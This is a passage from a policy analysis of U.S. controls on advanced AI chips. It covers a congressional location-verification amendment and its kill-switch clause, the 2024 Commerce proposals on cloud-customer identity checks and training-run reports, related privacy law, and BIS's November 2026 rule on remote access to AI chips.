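A government record of exported chips would be a more predictable target. Anyone who stole it would have a list of the world's AI data centres, with the location and user of each chip. The amendment requires Commerce to ask for comments on how companies should share information securely, and to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops later requirements, but it contains no specific safeguards for the record. Commerce could reduce the danger by recording each chip's country or region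 instead of its address. That would be enough to show that a chip isn't in China, but inspectors would still need to get the address from someone.

### The clause on kill switches

Some critics fear that mandatory location checks will lead to remote shutdown. A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would make it stop working outside an approved area. A location check does neither, but its software could be a first step toward either if a later government wanted to punish diversion as well as detect it.

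The June amendment states that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Commerce therefore could not claim that the act obliges it to demand a kill switch. Commerce could still choose to demand one without violating the clause, which only says that the amendment doesn't direct the Secretary to require such mechanisms.

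The difference could matter in the second round of requirements, when Commerce may impose further mechanisms it considers appropriate. A future Secretary might argue that these could include remote shutdown. A chipmaker would answer that Congress had singled out kill switches because it didn't want them, and a court might agree. The amendment also preserves Commerce's other powers under export-control law, including its power to attach conditions to licences. The clause would therefore do little to reassure a foreign buyer worried about a future administration.

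The wording on cybersecurity has also weakened slightly. The August 2025 U.S. House draft said that nothing in it required mechanisms that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The June text says "meaningfully undermine", which leaves room to require mechanisms that create a minor vulnerability.

The clause first appeared in the July draft, two weeks before the regulator's summons, so it was not a response to Beijing. It replaced the study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, which was closer to what critics feared.

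### Lost sales

Opponents also predict that foreign buyers will switch to Chinese chips to avoid American monitoring. No country has yet had a mandate like this one, so no sales figures exist to test the prediction. Sales to China are a poor guide. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, as Eastland reports. The sales at risk are mainly in places such as Southeast Asia and the Gulf, where buyers could more easily choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

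The sponsors argue that monitoring could open markets, because BIS might approve larger or faster shipments to countries it now treats with suspicion if it could check where the chips were. The June amendment directs Commerce to recommend ways to loosen export controls for products with security mechanisms. These would only be recommendations, however, and a buyer would have to accept the monitoring before knowing whether they led to looser controls. The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee's version to increase the number of licences that BIS refuses.

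Under the amendment, Commerce would also assess each year how competitive foreign chips were, and it could waive the act's requirements. To issue a waiver, it would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on U.S. competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing export-control powers hadn't dealt with the supply of foreign chips. It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days in advance.

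Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds enrol in Fleet Intelligence may soon provide some evidence. If many refuse and buy Chinese chips instead, the prediction will look much stronger. If they enrol, that will show only that they value Nvidia's chips more than they dislike the monitoring, which could change once Chinese chips are as good. They might also object more to a legal mandate than to a supplier's condition. In July 2025, China's regulator questioned Nvidia about its chips because of a proposal that Congress hadn't voted on.

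## Identifying cloud customers and reporting training runs: the 2024 Commerce proposals

BIS can know that a chip is in Malaysia without knowing who is renting it. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed two rules that would have supplied some of that information. One would have made U.S. cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report certain training runs. The other would have required quarterly reports from developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters (groups of chips wired together to work on one job). Neither took effect, but a later administration could reuse much of the text.

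Neither proposal relied on the export-control rules, since BIS regarded renting out computing as a service outside them.

### Who is renting

The first proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), appeared on 29 January 2024. It originated as a response to foreign hackers who rented U.S. servers for a short time and moved to new ones before investigators could get records. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told Commerce to propose identity checks on cloud customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended that mandate to foreign resellers and AI training. Both orders draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency.

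Because of this origin, the proposal covered far more than AI chips. It applied to "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing, storage or networking on which customers can run their own software. This included a data center full of H100s, a cheap virtual server, a free trial and a proxy service that hides its user's internet address. The duties would have applied to U.S. providers and U.S. resellers, but not to providers' foreign subsidiaries, which several commenters on an earlier notice had asked to exempt.

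Each provider would have had to collect at least:

- the customer's name and address and, for a company, its place of incorporation and beneficial owners;
- the places from which the customer would use the service;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer reached or managed the account, with dates and times.

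Providers would have asked all new customers for basic details to find out which were foreign, but would have had to verify only foreign customers and foreign owners. They could have used documents or other means, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them was unnecessary and too burdensome.

A beneficial owner was any individual who exercised substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. Suppose five foreign investors each own 20 percent of a Delaware company run by an American. If none of them has substantial control, the company would count as a U.S. customer and the provider wouldn't have to verify it. BIS asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean, and a broad definition would have made it harder to avoid verification this way.

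Providers would have kept customer files for two years after an account was closed or last used. Each year, they would have sent BIS a certification describing their procedures, their foreign resellers and any foreign accounts they had failed to verify. Investigators would have had to request an ordinary customer's file from the provider.

Foreign resellers would have needed equivalent procedures. A U.S. provider that knew a reseller hadn't fixed its failings would have had 30 days to end the relationship. The proposal was less clear about a reseller's own resellers, because it described a foreign reseller as someone with an account at a U.S. provider. Commerce could also have barred or restricted accounts for particular foreigners or whole countries linked to malicious cyber activity.

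A provider could have obtained an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved programme to deter abuse. Voluntary cooperation with law enforcement would have counted in the provider's favour. The exemption would have spared careful providers some paperwork, but it would also have rewarded them for giving investigators information without being compelled to.

### Reporting a foreign customer's training run

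A provider would also have had to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with possible uses in cyberattacks. The duty would have applied once the provider had "knowledge" of the transaction, in the same broad sense as in the EAR.

The report would have combined the customer's identity with:

- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and finish dates;
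- the model of chip;
- how the customer protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- any theft of weights or source code, or similar security failure, in the previous four years.

The provider would have had to get several of these answers from the customer.

The proposal set no compute threshold and didn't adopt the 10²⁶ operations that Executive Order 14110 had used as part of a temporary test. It left the technical conditions to "interpretive rules" that BIS would publish later. BIS could change these rules quickly because interpretive rules don't normally require public comment, though a provider might have argued that a binding threshold requires it.

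In one of BIS's examples, a U.S. company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits must report if it has reason to believe the developer will use them to train such a model. In another, a project becomes reportable after training has begun because the model turns out to be more capable than planned.

The customer wouldn't have needed permission to train. BIS might have learned of the run before it started if the customer signed a contract months ahead, but the report could have arrived two weeks into the run if the customer rented machines and began the same day.

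### Large models and clusters

The second proposal, in the Federal Register (2024) of 11 September, dealt with U.S. companies' own activities. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry to judge whether it can support national defence. Companies, universities and individuals would have had to notify BIS if they were doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

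- training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and connections faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The first threshold applies to the total operations in a training run (10²⁶), and the second to a cluster's peak speed (10²⁰ operations per second). An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the second threshold. The proposal didn't specify a bit length, and if BIS counted 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does twice as fast, about 50,000 would be enough. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40 percent of its peak, would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would take about 145 days, so a company might have to report the run but not the cluster.

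Network speed also affects what counts as a single cluster. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings and only a slow link between them would have two clusters, each below the 100,000-chip limit.

After receiving a short first notice, BIS would have sent the company questions about training plans, physical and digital security, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for each of the next seven quarters. Executive Order 14110 also called for companies to report each cluster's location and total computing power, but BIS's list of required topics was mostly about models, so BIS would have had to add its own questions about location.

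BIS expected zero to 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at first and estimated their combined burden at 5,000 hours a year. It said all or virtually all models then in use were below the 10²⁶ threshold.

The two proposals had different deadlines and very different penalties:

| | January proposal | September proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First report to BIS | Within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it; 30 days after the transaction if a foreign reseller was involved | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
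| Answers to BIS's questions | 15 days | 30 days, then 7 days for clarifications |
| Corrections | 15 days | 14 days |
| Maximum civil penalty | $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if greater | None stated |
| Maximum criminal penalty for wilful violations | $1 million and 20 years in prison | None stated; the Defense Production Act allows $10,000 and one year |

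A $10,000 fine is trivial for a company that can afford 100,000 H100s. The possibility of prison would probably have mattered more to the executives responsible.

### What happened after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered agencies to review everything they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his new AI policy. BIS doesn't appear to have finalised either proposal by early December 2026. It is less clear whether BIS has formally withdrawn them.

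The January proposal lost only part of its legal basis. Trump's 2021 order still supports identity checks on foreign customers, including those who sublease computing. The duty to report training runs and the specific instructions on foreign resellers came from the revoked order. Since IEEPA gives its powers to the president, Commerce would probably need a new order before it could require reports on training runs.

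The September proposal may be easier to revive because BIS's power to conduct industry surveys under the Defense Production Act comes from an older order, Executive Order 13603. BIS used that power on 26 January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies developing or planning very large models, and it could send another without finishing the rule.

A company might object that the act is for assessing industry's ability to support national defence and doesn't authorise general supervision of AI. BIS answered that the armed forces will depend on these models and need to know whether they are available, reliable and secure. It also argued that the defence industry must prepare for adversaries who use them. These are good reasons to ask about security or reliability, but weaker reasons to demand the results of every safety test a company has run on a consumer product.

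In the meantime, BIS had its May 2025 guidance on training models for companies from arms-embargoed countries. BIS also warned foreign companies that such training could put them on the Entity List if it had possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The guidance gives suppliers a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't require U.S. cloud providers to report regularly to BIS. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers customer checks at foreign data centres.

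### What the records would have shown, and to whom

Suppose a new company in Kuala Lumpur rents 8,000 H100s from a U.S. provider for three months. Under the January proposal, the provider would have recorded the names of the company and its owners. Its records might also have shown that the payment came from a bank in Shanghai and that most log-ins came from China. Either fact could have an innocent explanation, but together with such a large first order, they would be a good reason to ask whom the company was working for.

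BIS might still not have learned of the order. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the September threshold. If BIS had applied that threshold to foreign customers, the provider wouldn't have had to report the run. The file would have been useful only if the provider became suspicious or an investigator already had a reason to ask for it.

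The most obvious way to evade the checks is to use a false identity. In 2021 Commerce invited comments on its plans and received 21. Some commenters argued that malicious customers were savvy enough to avoid verification, while many others supported keeping records across a wide range of services. BIS chose flexible checks that providers could adapt to their own risks. A customer with a stolen passport might get past many of these checks, but would still need a payment method and an internet connection, which could give investigators other leads.

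Customers could also have hidden their work by splitting it among many small accounts. A provider could link accounts that share a payment card or an internet address, but it couldn't see the customer's accounts at other providers. Splitting suits hackers better than developers of frontier models, because large training runs work best on chips in one place with fast connections between them. Smaller runs, including some for military research, would be easier to divide.

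Some commenters in 2021 warned that strict measures would send foreign customers to providers based abroad. The January proposal would not have covered customers who made that move, or anyone who owned their chips instead of renting them. The September proposal would not have required reports from foreign developers who trained entirely abroad. These gaps matter most if foreign clouds can offer comparable chips. As long as U.S. companies control much of the supply, checks at U.S. clouds would still make a large project harder to hide.

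### When investigators can get records without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search. But in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records their bank keeps about them. Courts have mostly taken the same view of names and billing details held by online services. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for a week of phone-location records because they reveal so much about a person's movements. A cloud customer could argue that months of time-stamped log-ins are similarly revealing, although appeals courts have mostly declined to extend *Carpenter* to internet addresses.

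Congress added protections in the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which probably includes most clouds that rent out AI chips. How much protection a customer gets depends on what investigators want:

- **Basic subscriber details.** A subpoena is enough, and a judge doesn't have to approve it first. These details include the customer's name, address, session times, assigned internet address and source of payment.
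- **Other records about the customer.** Investigators need a court order, for which they must give specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. Detailed usage logs would probably fall here.
- **Content.** Investigators generally need a warrant based on probable cause. The statute allows weaker orders for some stored content, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for email, and the Justice Department has generally sought warrants since. A customer's uploaded training data would probably count as content, and weights computed from the data may too.

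The FBI can also demand some basic details with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval, in terrorism and counter-intelligence investigations.

The January proposal's list of customer data closely matches what investigators can already get by subpoena. Its identity checks would therefore have given investigators little new power to demand records, but would have made useful records more likely to exist.

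The training-run reports raised a harder problem under the Stored Communications Act, which forbids a provider to give customer records to the government unless an exception applies, such as legal process or the customer's consent. BIS wanted providers to send it names, payment details and log-in addresses routinely, without a subpoena. A regulation can't override a statute, so providers might have had to get customers' consent in their contracts, or BIS might have had to show that IEEPA authorised the demand. The September proposal largely avoided the problem because companies would have reported on themselves.

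A court could also have looked at how BIS inspected the files. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police see hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge the demand first. A list of cloud customers is quite similar to a guest register. BIS's right to obtain copies of providers' written procedures on ten days' notice is easier to defend because those documents wouldn't normally name customers.

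The proposal was so broad that it would have reduced customers' privacy even if BIS never inspected their records. A dissident who rented a U.S. proxy service to get around censorship might have had to give a real name and address, which the provider would then have had to protect from hackers. The proposal would have required providers to limit access to employees with a need to know and to use encryption or similar safeguards.

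### Foreign privacy law and trade secrets

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what a provider may collect and send. It protects the names of a company's owners and staff, and often their internet addresses, but not the company's name as such. A provider needs a lawful basis for handling this information. A legal duty counts only if it comes from EU law or a member state's law, so a provider complying with the Commerce proposals would have needed another basis, such as its legitimate interest in preventing abuse. It would then have had to weigh that interest against the person's rights.

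Sending the data to the United States requires a separate justification. The GDPR recognises a foreign authority's demand for data only if an international agreement supports it, though other grounds for a transfer may apply. The U.S. CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers subject to U.S. jurisdiction to produce data they control even if it is stored abroad, so a provider could face conflicting duties. China's Data Security Law is stricter in one respect, because it forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval.

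The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had tried to make the January proposal consistent with international obligations, reasoning that the information either wasn't protected or fell under an exemption. That is too confident where European customers are concerned. Identity checks by a U.S. provider are probably manageable under the GDPR, but routine reports to a U.S. agency are much harder to reconcile with it.

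Developers do not want competitors to know how many chips they have rented or when their next training run will start. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority. An exemption in the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information from people who request government records.

The Defense Production Act also bars publication of confidential survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces up to a year in prison. Other agencies could still use the information, and foreign intelligence services could still steal it. BIS called the September data "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing them, but planned to receive the quarterly notices by email.

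### What banks have learned about identity checks

Mayer Brown (2024) compared the January proposal with the customer identification programmes that banks have run for years. The government made the same comparison to defend the proposal, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. Banks must also form a reasonable belief about who a customer is, and U.S. rules on companies' bank accounts have used the same 25 percent ownership test. But the cloud version would have been weaker, because banks collect identification numbers and keep identifying information for five years after an account closes.

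Complying with anti-money-laundering rules is expensive, particularly for small banks. In a 2020 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the costs at 11 banks. Compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Verifying customers' identities was the most expensive part, at an average of 29 percent of compliance costs. Eleven banks are too few to represent the industry, but the pattern suggests that the proposed cloud rule would also have been a greater burden for a small reseller than for Amazon or Microsoft.

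Nobody knows how many criminals pass a bank's identity check, because those who go undetected aren't counted. Three political scientists, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested identity checks in a related business by posing as would-be customers and emailing more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients. *Global Shell Games*, their 2012 report, says that 48 percent of the replies didn't ask for proper identification and 22 percent didn't ask for any. A cloud provider could carefully verify a company set up this way and still not know who controlled it.

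False alarms are also common. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group that wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and sent the government more than 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports. If that share held for all the reports, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the other reports may still have been useful. But BIS has far fewer staff than the agencies that read bank reports, and it could not have handled nearly this many alerts.

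BIS estimated that its January proposal would cost from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The range is wide partly because BIS didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. It estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the details and recording them would take 20 minutes on average. For a million foreign customers, that comes to about 333,000 hours, or roughly 170 employees working full-time for a year.

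Checking only customers who rent large numbers of AI chips would cost much less, because there are far fewer of them and providers already negotiate with many of them in person. BIS refused to exempt small providers because an attacker could use any of them. That reason is sound if the aim is to catch hackers, who may need only one cheap server. A rule meant to find Chinese companies training large models could ignore most small accounts and focus on establishing who owns the large ones.

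## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

In November 2026 BIS adopted a rule that requires data centres abroad to get a licence before providing large amounts of computing on advanced U.S. chips to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Unlike the 2024 proposals, the rule is in force. It also leaves most customer records with private companies. Data centres check their customers, chip sellers check the data centres, and BIS can ask to see the results.

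BIS (2026) dated its announcement 15 November, though most law firms give the release date as 16 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect when it was published on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

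### What needs a licence

The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. A restricted company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

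Restricted companies already faced limits on buying chips. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that their subsidiaries need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. The new rule applies a similar test to renting chips remotely. BIS's stated fears include faster development of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

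The rule covers data centres abroad even if a U.S. company runs them. But it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported, as National Law Review points out. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, though other controls on weapons and military-intelligence work would still apply.

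Section 744.24 also covers chips that are already installed. If an operator starts using them to serve restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips haven't moved. The operator then needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original import. Re-exporters who know of a prohibited use can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because they can't rely on the EAR's usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of U.S. content.

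One exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content for users. Online retailers and social media companies rely on them. A data centre can provide unlimited computing for such a system, as long as the system does nothing else and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify.

This exception will be hard to enforce. A customer can use the same H100s to rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, and checking the customer's name and ownership would not reveal the change. Unless the operator measures what the chips are doing, it has to trust the customer's claim that the use is exclusive.

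### The threshold in chips

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold by that number gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

So a data centre can provide restricted companies with 757 H100s without a licence under section 744.24, but not 758. Newer chips reach the threshold sooner, as National Law Review's calculations show:

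| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold is low for a data centre. BIS's May 2025 guidance pointed exporters towards sites above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s fit in 95 servers, which draw roughly 1 megawatt. Running for a year at 40 percent of peak speed, these chips would perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the total that would have triggered a report under the September 2024 proposal. The rule can therefore cover projects well short of the largest training runs, and BIS may receive applications for fairly ordinary business computing.

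BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital. If an operator rents restricted companies 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta, and runs the two sites as one cloud, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a licence.

The rule does not seem to add together chips rented from unconnected operators. A Chinese company could rent 3,500 H100s, 700 from each of five separate clouds, and each cloud would be below the threshold. As with the 2024 proposals, splitting the work would hinder one very large training run more than many smaller jobs. It is unclear whether the sites would count as linked if the customer connected them itself.

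### Two subsidiaries in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company has a data centre with 4,000 H100s and rents 500 to each of two subsidiaries of one Chinese parent. One subsidiary has its headquarters in Kuala Lumpur and the other in Singapore. Each has access to 7,916,000 TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they have 15,832,000, about a third above it.

The operator should add the two subsidiaries' computing together. WilmerHale describes the threshold as covering the access that restricted companies receive at the data centre, so even two unrelated Chinese tenants would be counted together. The shared parent matters because the location of its headquarters makes both subsidiaries restricted companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises the threshold as applying to computing for "a" restricted company, which could suggest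 a separate count for each. Even then, the two could be counted together, because the rule covers computing provided "to or for" such a company and both subsidiaries may be working for the parent.

When the licence becomes necessary depends on the order of events:

- **The chips haven't been delivered.** The seller needs a licence to send even one of them to this Malaysian operator, because of a separate requirement for Malaysia. If the seller knows about the planned rentals, it needs authorisation under section 744.24 as well.
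- **The chips are installed and the first subsidiary is already renting 500.** The operator can give the second subsidiary 257 more without a licence under section 744.24. It needs one before providing the 258th.
- **Both subsidiaries were renting before 19 November 2026.** The operator has 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue.

To apply the rule, the operator must know where each tenant's ultimate parent is headquartered, how many chips each tenant can use at this site and linked sites, and whom each tenant is working for. If the operator checked only the tenants' own addresses, it would find one customer in Malaysia and one in Singapore, and count zero TPP towards the threshold.

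The 90-day period applies to data centres that were already providing "significant" computing to restricted companies. The operator has to obtain the licence by the deadline, so an application still pending at BIS isn't enough. WilmerHale notes that the rule neither defines "significant" for this purpose nor identifies the prohibition that the licence would lift. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which would be a serious threat to a company that needs to replace its chips or add more.

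BIS also says an older control already covers some rentals. Under its reading of section 744.23, exporters have needed a licence since 2023 for chips going to a data centre where a restricted company remotely uses more than half of the total computing. In the Malaysian example, the two subsidiaries use 25 percent, so this control doesn't require a licence. If the data centre had only 1,600 chips, they would use 62.5 percent, and a licence could be required if BIS counted them as one user. A data centre with 400 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, would need a licence under the older control despite being well below the new threshold. BIS says violators should disclose what they did, which may surprise companies that thought such rentals were lawful.

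### The five countries

The licence requirement for Malaysia also applies to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It covers advanced chips sent to or transferred within these countries, whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. When reviewing an application, BIS will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor.

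Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties, but other law firms name only the five. The lists may differ because the rule restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the Emirates.

U.S.-headquartered recipients, including their foreign subsidiaries, are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier reports each month to BIS. Katten describes the reporting duty as the recipient's, but WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster assign it to the supplier. As National Law Review explains, the report is due on the first working day of the following month and must include:

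- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product's name, export classification and TPP;
- the quantity and the date.

The list doesn't include serial numbers. BIS could learn that an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary received 2,000 H100s in March, but an inspector would need the company's own records to tell whether the 2,000 chips in the building were the same ones. The reports also don't show who rents the chips after delivery. A Chinese customer can rent from large American companies as well as from unknown resellers, though BIS may be right to trust the large companies more.

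### What a seller has to find out

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen. A seller that has good reason to think a contract with a Chinese tenant exists may therefore have knowledge of it, even if the seller hasn't seen the contract.

The rule requires exporters to make inquiries even if they have noticed nothing suspicious. A note in section 744.24 says they should obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. BIS included indirect ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule by reorganising or spinning off a subsidiary.

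These ownership checks are wider than the licence test most law firms describe. Suppose a company has its headquarters and ultimate parent in Singapore, but a Chinese investor owns 30 percent of it. The seller's file should mention the investor if the stake gives it any ownership or control, but the company's computing may not count towards the threshold. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), however, treats the licence test as also covering companies owned or controlled from D:5 countries. A cautious operator would count the Singaporean company's computing until BIS clarified the point.

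If the data centre declines to answer or can't, that is a red flag, and the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller then has to resolve the red flag, obtain a licence or cancel the sale. This is a major change from the usual position, in which a seller that asked nothing had a fair chance of avoiding liability. Honest sellers can also tell reluctant customers that competitors selling the same chips are supposed to ask the same questions.

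Other warning signs come from BIS's May 2025 guidance. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists customers that never received advanced chips before October 2022, companies with little or no online presence, unknown installation addresses, and customers or parent companies whose headquarters the seller can't determine. Any of these might have an innocent explanation, particularly in an industry with so many new companies, but checking them before a sale takes little effort.

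When a sale needs no licence, the seller must tell the recipient that a later change of use may require one and that whoever makes the change must obtain it. This notice matters because a seller can't predict every future tenant. It also makes it harder for an operator to claim ignorance of the rule.

BIS can avoid the question of what a seller knew by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells the seller that it needs a licence for specified items going to a particular recipient or destination. BIS would first need information of its own, perhaps from an informant or an intelligence agency.

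### What the checks can detect

Ownership checks should catch a subsidiary that appears in its parent's accounts, a tenant whose Chinese parent is listed in the local business registry, and an operator that has never asked who its customers are. They can also expose a customer that gives two suppliers different answers. This is useful because many companies had no reason to hide their ownership before the rule.

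Hidden ownership is harder to find. A Chinese company could ask a Malaysian resident to hold its shares in a local company, or put a holding company between them in a country with no public register of owners. The data centre would then record a Malaysian customer with a Malaysian owner. Bank records might show who provided the money, but a seller has no power to demand them.

Intermediaries cause a similar problem even when ownership is clear. The rule covers indirect access, so computing still counts if a data centre rents 1,000 chips to a Malaysian neocloud that then rents them to a company in Shenzhen. It also covers customers that train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Katten. But the data centre may see only the neocloud's name and a stream of encrypted traffic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises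 that operators may need to find out who their customers' customers are and how they use the computing.

A KYC audit, in which an independent auditor rechecks a sample of customer files, could catch some of what the data centre missed. The auditor could start with the largest customers, trace each one's owners in official registries, and compare its declared business with its payments, log-ins and computing use. A hidden buyer would need at least eight accounts to obtain 758 H100s if each account had fewer than 100 chips, and an auditor could look for directors, addresses or payment sources that those accounts share. The rule expects sellers to collect information about the data centre's checks, but not to repeat them.

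Megaspeed, the Singaporean data-centre company on Nvidia's no-sale list, shows why ownership has become important. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that the rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. The reported resignation is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's later statement that its compliance officer would report partly to Huang. The Vanguard USA also reported that U.S. officials had wanted to put Megaspeed on a special entity list. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

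These are second-hand allegations. No charges against the company were known by mid-November, and a related Singaporean police investigation found insufficient evidence of offences.

Counting Megaspeed's chips couldn't have shown who owned the company or who was renting its machines. Under the new rule, a seller would have to ask Megaspeed about its customers before supplying more chips. If Megaspeed refused to answer, the sale would be blocked unless BIS granted a licence or the seller resolved its doubts. False answers backed by convincing documents might still deceive the seller.

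### The reporting scheme that BIS abolished

The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have given the government more information directly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) combined worldwide licensing with authorisations for trusted data-centre operators. According to Mondaq, a "universal" authorisation would have let companies from the United States and certain allies build data centres in most of the world without further licences. A "national" authorisation would have covered specified locations up to a specified scale.

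In return, a universal operator would have had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. According to the pre-rescission regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, it would also have had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries under the authorisation or building data centres in countries it hadn't previously reported.

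The November 2026 rule is better suited than that scheme to finding out who uses the chips, because the duty to ask about customers applies to sellers and data centres of all sizes. It is less suited to tracking where large operators keep their chips. BIS no longer gets the advance notices and has to know which company's files to request. The monthly reports cover only sales to U.S.-headquartered recipients in five countries, which leaves out most of the operators BIS trusts least.

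Parts of the older approach had already continued in individual deals. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says the Trump administration applied many of the same KYC requirements to particular countries and projects. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register (2026), also required buyers in China to promise rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

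### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS first advised in January 2009 that cloud computing falls outside the EAR. It repeated that advice in 2014, according to another Wiley alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider doesn't ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. For example, a Chinese company that rents an H100 in Malaysia receives the results of its computation, but the chip stays in Malaysia.

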